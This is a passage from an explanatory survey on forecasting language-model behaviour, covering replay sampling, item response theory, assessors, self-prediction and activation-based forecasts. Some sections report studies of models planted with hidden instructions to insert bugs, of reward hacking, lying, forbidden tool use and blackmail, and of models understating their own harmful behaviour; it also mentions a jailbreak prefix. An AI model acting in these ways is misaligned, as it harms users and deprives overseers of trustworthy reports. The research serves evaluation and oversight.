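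The number of replays depends mainly on how rare the behavior is. If a behavior occurs at rate r and the forecaster replays N conversations, the expected number of cases is rN, and the typical sampling error, as a fraction of the rate, is about

1 / √(rN)

If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, 200,000 replays give about 20 cases and an error of about 22 percent in the estimated rate. Halving that error takes four times as many replays, and measuring a failure ten times rarer with the same precision takes ten times as many, so measuring the rarest failures this way is impractical.

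OpenAI counters that the alternative is a large set of handmade tests, which take people time to write and cover only the failures they thought of. Replays mainly use computing power, and one set of conversations works for every category. The comparison is fair, but the GPT-5.4 results suggest that a replay adds little to the previous model's rates when a failure's rate is stable. Developers run replays to find out about failures whose rates change, including ones that the old model did not have.

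Similarity can also reduce the number of conversations a forecaster needs to replay. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to choose the conversations most worth evaluating. If failures cluster among similar prompts, a forecaster can replay more conversations from those clusters and weight the results so they still represent the full set of conversations.

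For outsiders, getting past conversations is a bigger obstacle than the cost of rerunning them. Few people besides a developer have its users' conversations. Outsiders can replay public ones instead, such as those in the WildChat collection, but the forecasts are rougher.

### When the new input has not yet arrived

Rerunning is least useful for forecasting what the model will do on one particular input.

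A forecaster who already has the input doesn't need past cases. To find out how often a model refuses the question about the neighbor's garage, the forecaster can ask the model 100 times, without using an embedding or assuming that similar prompts get similar replies.

But many forecasts are useful only if they come before the model runs. A router meant to save money can't do so if it sends every query to every model to see which does best. Running an agent to find out whether it will delete a customer's files puts those files at risk, unless a simulator can stand in for the real system.

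If the new inputs haven't been written yet, the forecaster can rerun only past inputs on the new model. This gives an estimate of how often the behavior will occur on next month's prompts, provided that they resemble last month's. For any single new prompt, the rerun alone gives only that overall base rate. To do better, the forecaster has to look at how the model behaved on the past prompts most similar to the new one.

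The two methods work well together. Suppose a developer replays the five garage prompts through a new model, which still refuses to explain how burglars open garage doors but now answers the question about the neighbor's shed. The updated archive has one refusal in five, so the analog forecast for the new prompt falls from 40 to 20 percent. Replaying each neighbor many times would also remove much of the noise in a small sample of neighbors.

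Rerunning the past inputs on the new model means the forecast no longer depends on what an old model did. Those inputs still have to be relevant to the new one, and the closest is still about the user's own door.

A replay also cannot reveal the effect of something that no past prompt contains, such as Ho's "Hitler mode:" prefix, and neither can a stored answer.

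## The case for predicting from task demands and model abilities

Suppose a model without a calculator correctly gives the prime factors of 91, which are 7 and 13, and is then asked for the prime factors of 64,089,225,737. The two questions differ only in the number, so most embeddings will place them close together, and someone forecasting from the nearest neighbor will predict another right answer. But the smallest prime factor of the new number is 104,729, and a person trying the primes in order would need 10,000 divisions to find it. Rerunning the old question on a newer model wouldn't improve the forecast, since the newer model would also get 91 right.

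Because of such cases, some researchers would measure how much ability a question demands and how much the model has, and predict from the difference rather than from the question's resemblance to past ones.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychologists developed item response theory to analyze exams. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

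P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. With invented difficulties, the two factoring questions look like this:

| Question | Difficulty | Chance for a model of ability 0 | Chance for a model of ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime factors of 91 | −2 | 88% | 95% |
| Prime factors of 64,089,225,737 | 3 | 5% | 12% |

For a model of ability 1, the nearest-neighbor forecast is 100 percent and the Rasch forecast is 12 percent. The difficulties come from other test-takers' results. If models of ability 0 factor the large number about once in 20 tries, its difficulty is about 3. In practice, a program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together by choosing the values that make the recorded answers most likely.

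A common extension also gives each question a slope a, so that P = σ(a(θ − b)). A question with a steep slope separates able from less able models sharply. With a slope of 2, the 12 percent chance would fall to 2 percent.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on defending software, illustrates the method on current models. Eleven agents attempted 250 tasks four times each, and the researchers fitted a Rasch model to the results. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77 percent for a top group that includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 61 percent for a middle group and 42 percent for a bottom group. The top and bottom groups are about 1.5 apart on the ability scale, so on a harder task that the bottom group solves 10 percent of the time, the top group should succeed about 34 percent of the time. On 66 of the tasks, even the strongest agent has a predicted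 chance of success below 50 percent.

Forecasts of this kind depend on each question's difficulty, but a question nobody has tried has no measured difficulty yet, so someone has to estimate it from the text.

### Assessors and the 100-question test

An assessor is a separate predictor, trained on past results, that estimates whether a model will succeed on an input before the model answers. It can use any feature of the input, so a kNN forecaster could serve as one. Many assessors start from an embedding and learn which parts of it correlate with success.

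Training a separate assessor for each new model requires that model to answer thousands of questions first. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to avoid this by training a single assessor on many models. The assessor received features of the question and the model's record of right and wrong answers on a fixed set of 100 reference questions, so a new model had to answer only those 100.

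They tested this on two collections. One held 37,529 reasoning questions, with results for 14 OpenAI models. They trained the assessor on models up to GPT-3.5 and had it predict four versions of GPT-4. The other held 4,285 questions, and there the new models were Claude and Llama models that the assessor had never met. (All of these are now long out of date.)

On new questions of the same kinds, the shared assessor did only slightly worse than one built for the particular model from that model's answers to as many as 26,000 questions. Using more than 100 reference questions helped little, and choosing them at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully.

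Item response theory suggests why so few can be enough. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the questions)

With 100 questions that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.2 in log-odds. An error of that size would shift a forecast near 50 percent by about 5 percentage points. More questions would make the ability estimate more precise, but the forecast would still depend on how hard the new question is.

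The method failed when the researchers held out whole kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic. Every predictor got worse, and none was consistently best. In four of these seven tests, the shared assessor did worse than a simpler one that ignored either the new model's answers or all the earlier models. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may not capture what makes questions hard in general, or that the models may be inherently unpredictable on unfamiliar material.

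Their result is also weaker evidence against predicting from similarity than it may seem. In seven of the nine tests, the version they selected described each question by its similarity to the 100 reference questions, so it was itself close to an analog forecast.

### How many inputs can a user accept?

A person who relies on a model may care less about an assessor's average error than about which inputs they can safely give the model. The benchmark *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by scoring a model and its assessor as a pair. The user sets a maximum error rate, such as 10 percent, and accepts only inputs whose predicted chance of success is above some threshold. The score is the largest share of inputs the user can accept without exceeding that error rate.

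Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the model gets 70 right:

| Assessor's forecast | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 39 |
| 75% | 30 | 22 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |

Accepting the first group gives an error rate of 2.5 percent, and adding the second raises it to 13 percent. So the pair scores 40 percent at a tolerance of 5 or 10 percent, and 70 percent at a tolerance of 20 percent. If the assessor had given every question the same forecast, the user could not have accepted any answers at these tolerances, because 30 percent of all the answers are wrong.

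The score depends on the model's accuracy as well as the assessor's forecasts. A model with 85 percent accuracy scores 100 percent at a tolerance of 20 even if its assessor can't distinguish the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong. This suits a user choosing a system, but judging the forecasts themselves requires looking at the stricter tolerances or the assessor's own scores.

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 models with assessors built from four kinds of embedding and three standard classifiers, making 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult exam questions, and tested them on the rest. Most were only slightly better than uninformative baselines, and some were worse. The best had an area under the ROC curve near 0.7. The best adjusted Brier score, which can be read like a skill score relative to predicting the model's average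 success rate, was about 0.15.

Several pairs scored well at a tolerance of 20 percent, but that is easy when the best model is right 75 percent of the time. At 10 percent the share of acceptable inputs fell drastically, and below 5 percent it was close to zero for every assessor. The shares were lower still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning questions unlike those in training, and the pairs that had done best on MMLU-Pro were no longer the best. So a user who chose a pair by its score on familiar data would have had little assurance that it would work well on new data.

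The benchmark supplies these deliberately simple assessors as baselines. But their results show that a general embedding is of little use for predicting whether a model will get a particular exam question right.

### Rating what a question demands

The most developed alternative replaces the embedding with ratings of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). Each rubric describes levels of demand from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions per level. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it.

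A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to succeed by guessing. Working out whether 64,089,225,737 is prime takes much the same mathematics as finding its factors, but a model can answer the first question correctly by guessing "no".

The levels are meant to be absolute. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), they follow a rule of thumb

level ≈ log_B(√B / p)

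where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a fixed base. Each further level therefore divides that share by B. If B were 10, about 3 percent of people would solve a level 2 question, and 0.3 percent a level 3 question.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

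The researchers use the ratings to measure a model's abilities in the same units. For each scale, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy on this set from 62 percent to below 40 but leave its ability at 4.3.

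The 18 abilities form the model's profile, and comparing this profile with a question's demands gives a forecast and a reason for it. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2, and the model's strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

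To make exact forecasts, the researchers trained a separate assessor on the 19 numbers for each of 15 models. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past questions into small groups using tests such as whether the logic demand is above 3. Its forecast for a new question is the success rate of the group that question falls into. The researchers compared these assessors with random forests using GloVe embeddings, which average a fixed list of numbers for each word, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

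The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Assessor | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no better than the trained Llama model at telling successes from failures, but once the ratings exist, training a predictor on them is much faster. It took 4 seconds for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The ratings gain an advantage as the tasks become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the embedding forecasts were worse than guessing overall. For GPT-4o they scored 0.40, so they tended to rank its failures above its successes, while the demand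 ratings scored 0.83. The ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their forecasts differed from the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the embeddings and the Llama model.

This is the strongest evidence for the demand view, and it concerns the situation where analog forecasts are weakest. Yet predictions from the ratings also became less accurate, especially for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the area fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models of early 2025 often succeeded even at level 5, and today's are much stronger, so the scales need higher levels before they can be of much use for predicting current models.

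The scores also pool questions from many benchmarks, some much easier than others, which inflates them just as pooling topics inflates scores for refusals. GloVe embeddings reached 0.81 on the mixture, while the best assessors in *PredictaBoard*, some of them using much better embeddings, reached only about 0.7 on MMLU-Pro alone. The models also differ, but pooling probably explains part of the gap.

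### Estimating the difficulty of an agent's task

Difficulty forecasts are more useful for agent tasks than for exam questions, because running an agent costs more. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that a single run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs $350 to $500. They fitted a Rasch model to published results on four coding benchmarks, then trained a linear formula to predict each task's difficulty from the problem, its tests and its solution. With either an embedding or a language model's ratings on 15 criteria as input, the formula gave better forecasts for new tasks than the agent's average success rate did. Using both inputs helped slightly.

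Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, use a harder test, with 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. They first show why the usual score, the area under the ROC curve, makes such forecasts look better than they are. A forecast that uses only each agent's ability and treats all tasks as equally difficult still scores 0.715, because successes come mostly from strong agents and failures from weak ones. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raises the score to 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish between tasks within a benchmark. Using the true fitted difficulties gives a score of 0.937.

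They therefore measured how well the predictions ordered the tasks within each benchmark, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the predicted order matches the actual order and 0 means the two are unrelated.

| Information used | Known benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embedding | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| A small model's uncertainty about each next word | 0.19 | 0.14 |
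| Everything combined | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The embedding was hardly more informative than the length of the text. This supports the claim that similar meaning doesn't imply similar difficulty, though Krsteski and Meyer used one fairly small embedding model and note that a stronger one might do better. Ge and colleagues' embeddings were also based on more information, since they covered the solution and the tests.

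But 0.23 is a poor result for the other side as well. Knowing that difficulty determines success doesn't help a forecaster much if they can't tell how difficult a new task is.

### From abilities to tendencies

Everything so far concerns right and wrong answers. More ability never makes a model less likely to answer correctly, so a curve that only rises is the right shape. That shape doesn't suit caution, because a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

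Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the formula to such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each question gets a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of the right response is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and A raises the peak of the curve to 1. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest average value, $15. They set the limits for risk aversion at −3 and 1. With their basic slope of 1, a model at −1 will always choose correctly, one at 1 will do so about half the time, and a very risk-averse one at 3 will do so about 4 percent of the time.

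The researchers used prompts to push 12 models toward or away from four tendencies, and for most models the measured θ followed the push closely. They then tested whether also rating questions for these tendencies improves forecasts that already use the 18 demand scales. On six ordinary benchmarks, the added ratings made no clear difference when the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks. When a whole benchmark was held out of training, they produced a small but probably real improvement, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

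The tendency closest to a safety concern was answering beyond what the model knows. On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying passage, adding the rating for this tendency raised the average area from about 0.67 to 0.69. Even here, the researchers predicted only whether the model would respond correctly, not whether it would refuse or deliberately misbehave.

By October 2026, scales also existed for more worrying traits. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics for 28 propensities, including need for power, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and 8,376 test questions written by GPT-4o. A newer model, GPT-5.1, then judged for each question which range of the trait would lead to the right choice. It gave exactly the intended range for 30.5 percent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83 percent.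 For psychopathy, exact agreement was only 6 percent.

This shows that two language models read the rubrics in roughly the same way. Romero and colleagues have not yet measured any AI system with the battery, so nobody knows whether a high score for Machiavellianism predicts that a model will deceive a user. They say that the quality of the rubrics will depend on such predictions.

The approach may suit refusals better than these results suggest. One could model the chance of refusal as σ(θ − b), where θ is the model's caution and b is the harmlessness of the request. A person rating the harmlessness of the garage prompts would notice whose door it was.

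### The reply from those who favor similarity

Defenders of analog forecasting first object that demand ratings cost more than embeddings, because a capable language model must apply 18 rubrics to every new prompt. Zhou and colleagues' collection required 289,944 ratings. For a router meant to save money on short questions, the ratings could easily cost more than the answers. The rating model must also recognize difficulty in questions it may be unable to solve.

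People also have to choose the scales, and a set without a scale for ownership would miss the distinction in the garage example. The 18 scales describe what a model needs to succeed at a task, but a model that refuses to explain lock-picking usually has all the knowledge it needs.

Routing is another weak point. Routers based on item response theory have done worse than kNN in some comparisons. If each model has a single ability score, the formula ranks the most able model first on every question, so cost would be the only reason to choose another. A useful router has to find the questions on which a generally weaker model does better, which requires several abilities per model or some other record of each model's peculiarities. Language models have many peculiarities. For example, they can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one in the same field, which a single difficulty scale treats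 as chance.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues compared their ratings with basic embeddings, and they did not try kNN with either. Their own assessor is a random forest, which forecasts a weighted average of the outcomes of past questions that landed in the same groups as the new one. It therefore resembles an analog forecast, with similarity defined by demands instead of wording. *Scales++* (2025) already treats such ratings as a kind of embedding, but uses them to choose small test sets.

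A forecaster could do the same with kNN by searching the archive for the questions whose ratings are closest to the new question's. The nearest neighbor of a question asking for the factors of 64,089,225,737 would then be some other long calculation, and a question asking for the factors of 91 would be far away.

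## The case for asking or reading the model itself

Before a language model writes the first word of its reply to the garage prompt, its internal computation has already determined how likely each possible reply is. The reply it writes then depends only on random draws. An archive, a replay and a set of difficulty ratings are all ways to estimate those probabilities from outside the model. Some researchers instead use the model itself. They ask it what it would do, question it about an answer it has just given, study its written reasoning, or read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

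### Models that predict themselves

The easiest method is to describe a situation to the model and ask whether it would refuse. A correct answer doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge, since anyone familiar with chatbots might give the same answer. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which is a model's ability to predict its own behavior better than an outsider with the same information could.

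The best-known evidence for asking a model about itself comes from Binder and colleagues. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recounts that they fine-tuned models (trained them further) to predict properties of their own replies, and that these models did so better than other models given the same prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models predict similar models well and every model is most similar to itself, which could explain the whole advantage. If so, a closely related model, such as the developer's previous one, would predict the replies almost as well.

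*Can LLMs Introspect?* also covers an experiment in which researchers trained models to weigh the features of a choice in random proportions, then asked them how heavily they weighed each one. The reports correlated with the true weights at about 0.5, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training. But the training may simply have taught the models a fact about their preferences. Two surveys from late 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find that models show privileged access on some tasks, but not reliably.

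### Follow-up questions as measurements

A model's statements can carry information even if nobody takes them at face value. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer a question and then asked it about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?" GPT-4 wrote 40 of these. For each one they recorded z, the probability that the model gave to "yes". They then fitted a formula to past answers that they had already graded:

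chance that the answer is right = σ(β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₅₀z₅₀)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, and each β is a weight. If a model answers "yes" to a question more often after wrong answers, that question gets a negative weight in the fit, so even misleading replies are useful evidence.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve on school mathematics and programming problems for two models that are long out of date.

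| Task and model | One question about confidence | Agreement among repeated answers | About 50 follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Programming, GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Asking the model once whether it was confident was almost useless, but the pattern across 50 answers to follow-up questions was informative. On open Llama models, predictors using these answers often matched or beat predictors that read the activations. A predictor trained on one collection of short factual questions reached 0.79 or 0.90 on another, and one trained on a small Llama model reached 0.84 on a larger version. So a forecaster may not have to start again with every new model, at least within a family.

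The same method can detect some tampering. When Sam and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to slip bugs into the code it wrote, their predictor distinguished it from a clean copy at least 99 percent of the time. But the predictor had learned from examples of this kind of tampering, so the result doesn't show that it would notice an unfamiliar kind.

A larger limitation is that the questions come after the model has answered, so the method predicts whether an existing answer is right, not what the model will do next. That is early enough to withhold a doubtful answer, but too late for routers and agents, which need a forecast before the model runs.

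A forecaster could also treat the 50 probabilities as an embedding and look up the past answers with the most similar embeddings. This would be an analog forecast that uses the model's own outputs to measure similarity.

### One reasoning trace

A model's chain of thought often omits things that influenced its answer, such as a hint in the prompt, which limits how well people can predict the model's behavior by reading it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) therefore trains a second model to find patterns in the reasoning, whether or not they make sense to a human reader. This Behavior Forecaster starts as a copy of the model it will forecast. It takes one prompt, along with that model's reasoning and answer, and forecasts one of two quantities.

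- Rerun consistency is the chance that another run would give the same answer. The researchers ran each training prompt ten times. If seven runs agree, the target for each of those seven is 6/9, or 0.67.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt. If the model gives an answer in nine runs out of ten, but in only two out of ten after the researchers remove a sentence, the target is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.9, or 0.78.

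Analog forecasting lacks the kind of information the second quantity provides. A forecaster who knew that the refusal depended on the word "neighbor's" would know which feature the past prompts had to share with the new one.

The table gives rank correlations between forecasts and outcomes for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The other three predictors read the same traces without training for the task.

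| Predictor | Effect of removing part of the prompt | Same answer on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OLMo reading its own trace | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the two large models needed. OLMo did worst at reading its own reasoning, which is some evidence against the idea that a model understands itself best.

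Much of the forecaster's advantage on reruns seems to come from practice on past cases. Levy and colleagues also trained a network of the same design that started from random values, so it had learned nothing beforehand from OLMo or any other text. It still scored 0.48, well above both large models. The forecaster's advantage also varied by task. On logic puzzles it scored 0.63 and Claude 0.07, but Claude was slightly ahead on fact-checking, and the forecaster scored only 0.14 on mathematics problems.

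Without the reasoning, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 for reruns, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for removing parts of the prompt.

A forecaster who has a trace also still needs similar cases. When the researchers trained on two of their three collections and tested on the third, the correlations for reruns were 0.24, 0.12 and almost zero. Further training on examples from the third collection improved the correlations.

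### Activations before the first word

The methods above need at least one answer from the model. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) makes its forecast after the model has processed the prompt but before it has generated any output.

The researchers chose one layer of the model Qwen3.5-9B, where it computes 4,096 numbers for each token it reads or writes. They averaged these numbers over the whole reply, then trained a second network to predict that average using only what the model computed while reading the prompt. They used 500,000 prompts from real chats, with four replies to each.

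They measure success by R², which is the skill score with the average over all prompts as the baseline. Their best version scored 0.88 on new prompts from the same source. Without training on either, it scored 0.76 on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that bring out unexpected behavior, and 0.72 on an instruction-following test.

Part of that skill must come from information about the topic, which the baseline does not use, and one of the paper's experiments suggests that this part is large. He and Jiralerspong replaced Qwen3.5's activations on the prompt with those of an older model, Qwen2.5, and the score for predicting Qwen3.5's replies fell only from 0.86 to 0.81. For Gemma 4, which comes from a different developer, it fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Most of what the method predicts can thus be predicted from the activations of any capable model that reads the prompt. This would help someone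 who wants to use a cheap model to screen prompts for an expensive one, but it makes the method's accuracy poor evidence of self-knowledge.

To forecast behavior, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of real replies, which another model had labeled for problems such as deception or safety failures. They then applied these classifiers to the forecast activations. On 532 new WeirdChat prompts, this method ranked the troublesome replies better than a predictor that forecast behavior directly from the prompt's activations. It was better for all four groups of behavior, though some of the gains were small. Forecasting activations first may help because that step can learn from half a million unlabeled prompts, while labeled misbehavior is scarce.

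Two other versions predict how much the replies will vary, which normally takes many reruns to measure. On ordinary chats, the better one ranked prompts by variability with a correlation of 0.83 to the actual ranking, although it overstated the variance by about half. For Gemma 4, neither version's correlation exceeded 0.37.

### What models say about their own conduct

The most thorough test of simply asking a model how it will behave gave discouraging results. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations, which cover exam knowledge, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing wrong answers that earn more points (reward hacking), demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and extreme scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. It tested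 six small and mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those last three were each tested with reasoning off and again with reasoning set to low, which made twelve entries in total.

Each evaluation consists of conditions, such as exam subjects, and the forecaster predicts how often the model shows the behavior in each. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A forecaster who predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

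The researchers chose their prompts using one set of conditions and scored them once on another. They estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation and excluded the combinations where noise outweighed signal. They also wrote down thirteen expected outcomes in advance. Nine held fully and one held partly.

| Basis of the forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
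| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured history | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst, shown the same history | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

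The score of 0.04 partly reflects predictions that the behavior would never occur. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted for every subject that it would abandon a correct answer 0 percent of the time. Asking which of two situations made the behavior more likely raised the average score to 0.22, perhaps because the model no longer had to give a number that reflected badly on it.

Seeing its own record helped a model, but the analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of the same record. Claude might just be the better reader, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. The correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

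Models seem to describe how AI assistants behave in general. Their predictions from the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior. Asking about "you" mainly changed how high the predicted rates were. For harmful behaviors, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Explicit wording made this worse. When reward hacking was explicitly defined in the question as picking a wrong answer for points, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75 percent to zero.

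The larger models were no better at this. The difference in self-report was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

The 0.53 in the last row comes from measurements of other models under the same conditions, so comparing it with the 0.04 isn't fair. Blandfort and Pawar use it as a reference point and don't expect self-prediction to beat it. But it is clearly the better choice for a forecaster who has such measurements. Once they had accounted for it, self-report added nothing detectable, and predictions from the exact questions added only a little (a partial correlation of 0.12).

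### How much behavior is specific to one model

Self-knowledge can help only where models differ. To estimate how much they do, Blandfort and Pawar take r, the correlation between one model's rates and the average of the others, and c, the noise ceiling, which is the correlation that a perfect forecaster would get. Then

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the formula gives the share of reliable variation that other models don't account for. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, that share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 0.56.

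| Evaluation | Correlation with other models' average | Model-specific share |
|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Reward hacking | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Using forbidden tools | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Handing customers to a human | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −0.09 | 0.97 |

Exam knowledge has the smallest share even though its correlation is lower than that of reward hacking. The researchers used only 20 questions per subject for exam knowledge and 60 for reward hacking, so more of the mismatch in exam knowledge is noise.

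Other models are therefore very good analogs for capability, probably because they all learn from much the same text, but they are poor analogs for some conduct. Refusals, and whether an agent gives in when a customer demands a forbidden flight change, depend more on how the developer trained the model. An archive for forecasting such conduct must include past cases from the model being predicted.

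The division between capability and conduct has exceptions, though. Reward hacking is misconduct, yet its pattern is almost the same in every model. This may be because the test uses exam questions, so the rates partly reflect what models know about each subject. Lying under pressure also correlated fairly strongly with the other models' average, at 0.73.

The 0.97 figure comes from only seven test conditions. On the development conditions, the correlation was 0.32, which would put the share at about 0.9 or lower. The researchers use the shares to rank the evaluations, not as exact amounts, and note that each share is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself.

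Like any measure based on correlation, the share also doesn't reflect how often a model breaks the rules overall. A model that broke the rules exactly twice as often as the others in every condition would have a share of zero.

A large model-specific share doesn't make the behavior easy to forecast from the model's own record. On the airline's rules, models shown their own histories scored 0.15 and the analyst scored −0.12. None of the study's methods averaged a model's results on the most similar conditions, so it's unknown whether an analog forecast would have done better. The closest method ran each model on newly invented scenarios of the same kind, 25 per condition. It scored only 0.14 on average, although it was the best method for the blackmail scenarios, at 0.56. Writing new cases to fill gaps in an archive may therefore work less well than expected, because an invented case can match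 the description of a situation without recreating the pressure that produces the behavior.

### Rates and single replies

All these correlations concern rates over many prompts. Methods that read activations or reasoning traces forecast something about a single prompt, and they use information that Blandfort and Pawar never gave their predictors, so the correlations don't refute those methods.

Their own fine-tuning experiment shows that a model can get better at predicting single replies without getting much better at reporting how often it behaves a certain way. Following Binder and colleagues, they trained four models on 30,000 examples to predict a property of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new categories of prompts rose from 46 to 74 percent, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common answer. But the correlation between its self-reported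 rates and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved at predicting single replies without a comparable gain on rates.

Training directly on rates helped more, but mostly on the kinds of questions in the training data. It also changed the behavior the model was learning to predict, so the model's predictions partly described its earlier behavior.

As a possible explanation, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the coming reply, and training only has to connect that information to an answer. They suggest that no single prompt produces activations that contain the model's rate over hundreds of other prompts. They leave the direct test, trying to read a model's rates from its activations, to later work.

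If they are right, the way to forecast a rate is to forecast each prompt separately and average the results. Their method with the exact questions already did this, asking about 20 questions one at a time, and reached only 0.24. Activation forecasts might do better, since they don't depend on the model's reports about itself. A developer could run the model over last month's prompts, stop before the first word of each reply, and average the forecasts. He and Jiralerspong did not test such averages against measured rates.

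## Do similar cases add anything beyond averages?

An analog forecast can look skillful merely because most of a new question's nearest neighbors share its topic. If the neighbors add no information beyond the topic, a table of averages by topic would predict just as well.

Defenders and critics of analog forecasting disagree first about whether similar past cases add any information beyond averages. Most of the evidence comes from routers, which choose a model for each question, because researchers build them by running many models on the same questions. Routing is also a demanding test, because learning that a question is hard for every model doesn't help a router that selects only for accuracy.

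### Twenty-one routers at the same level

In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five collections of questions, using up to six embeddings for each. The models kNN chose answered correctly 76.95 percent of the time on average, compared with 77.01 percent for the best router, a trained one called Zooter. On each collection, the top five routers scored within about half a percentage point of one another, and none of the differences that the researchers could test was statistically significant.

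All of them did much worse than an oracle, which uses every model's graded answer to pick a model that answered correctly, if any did.

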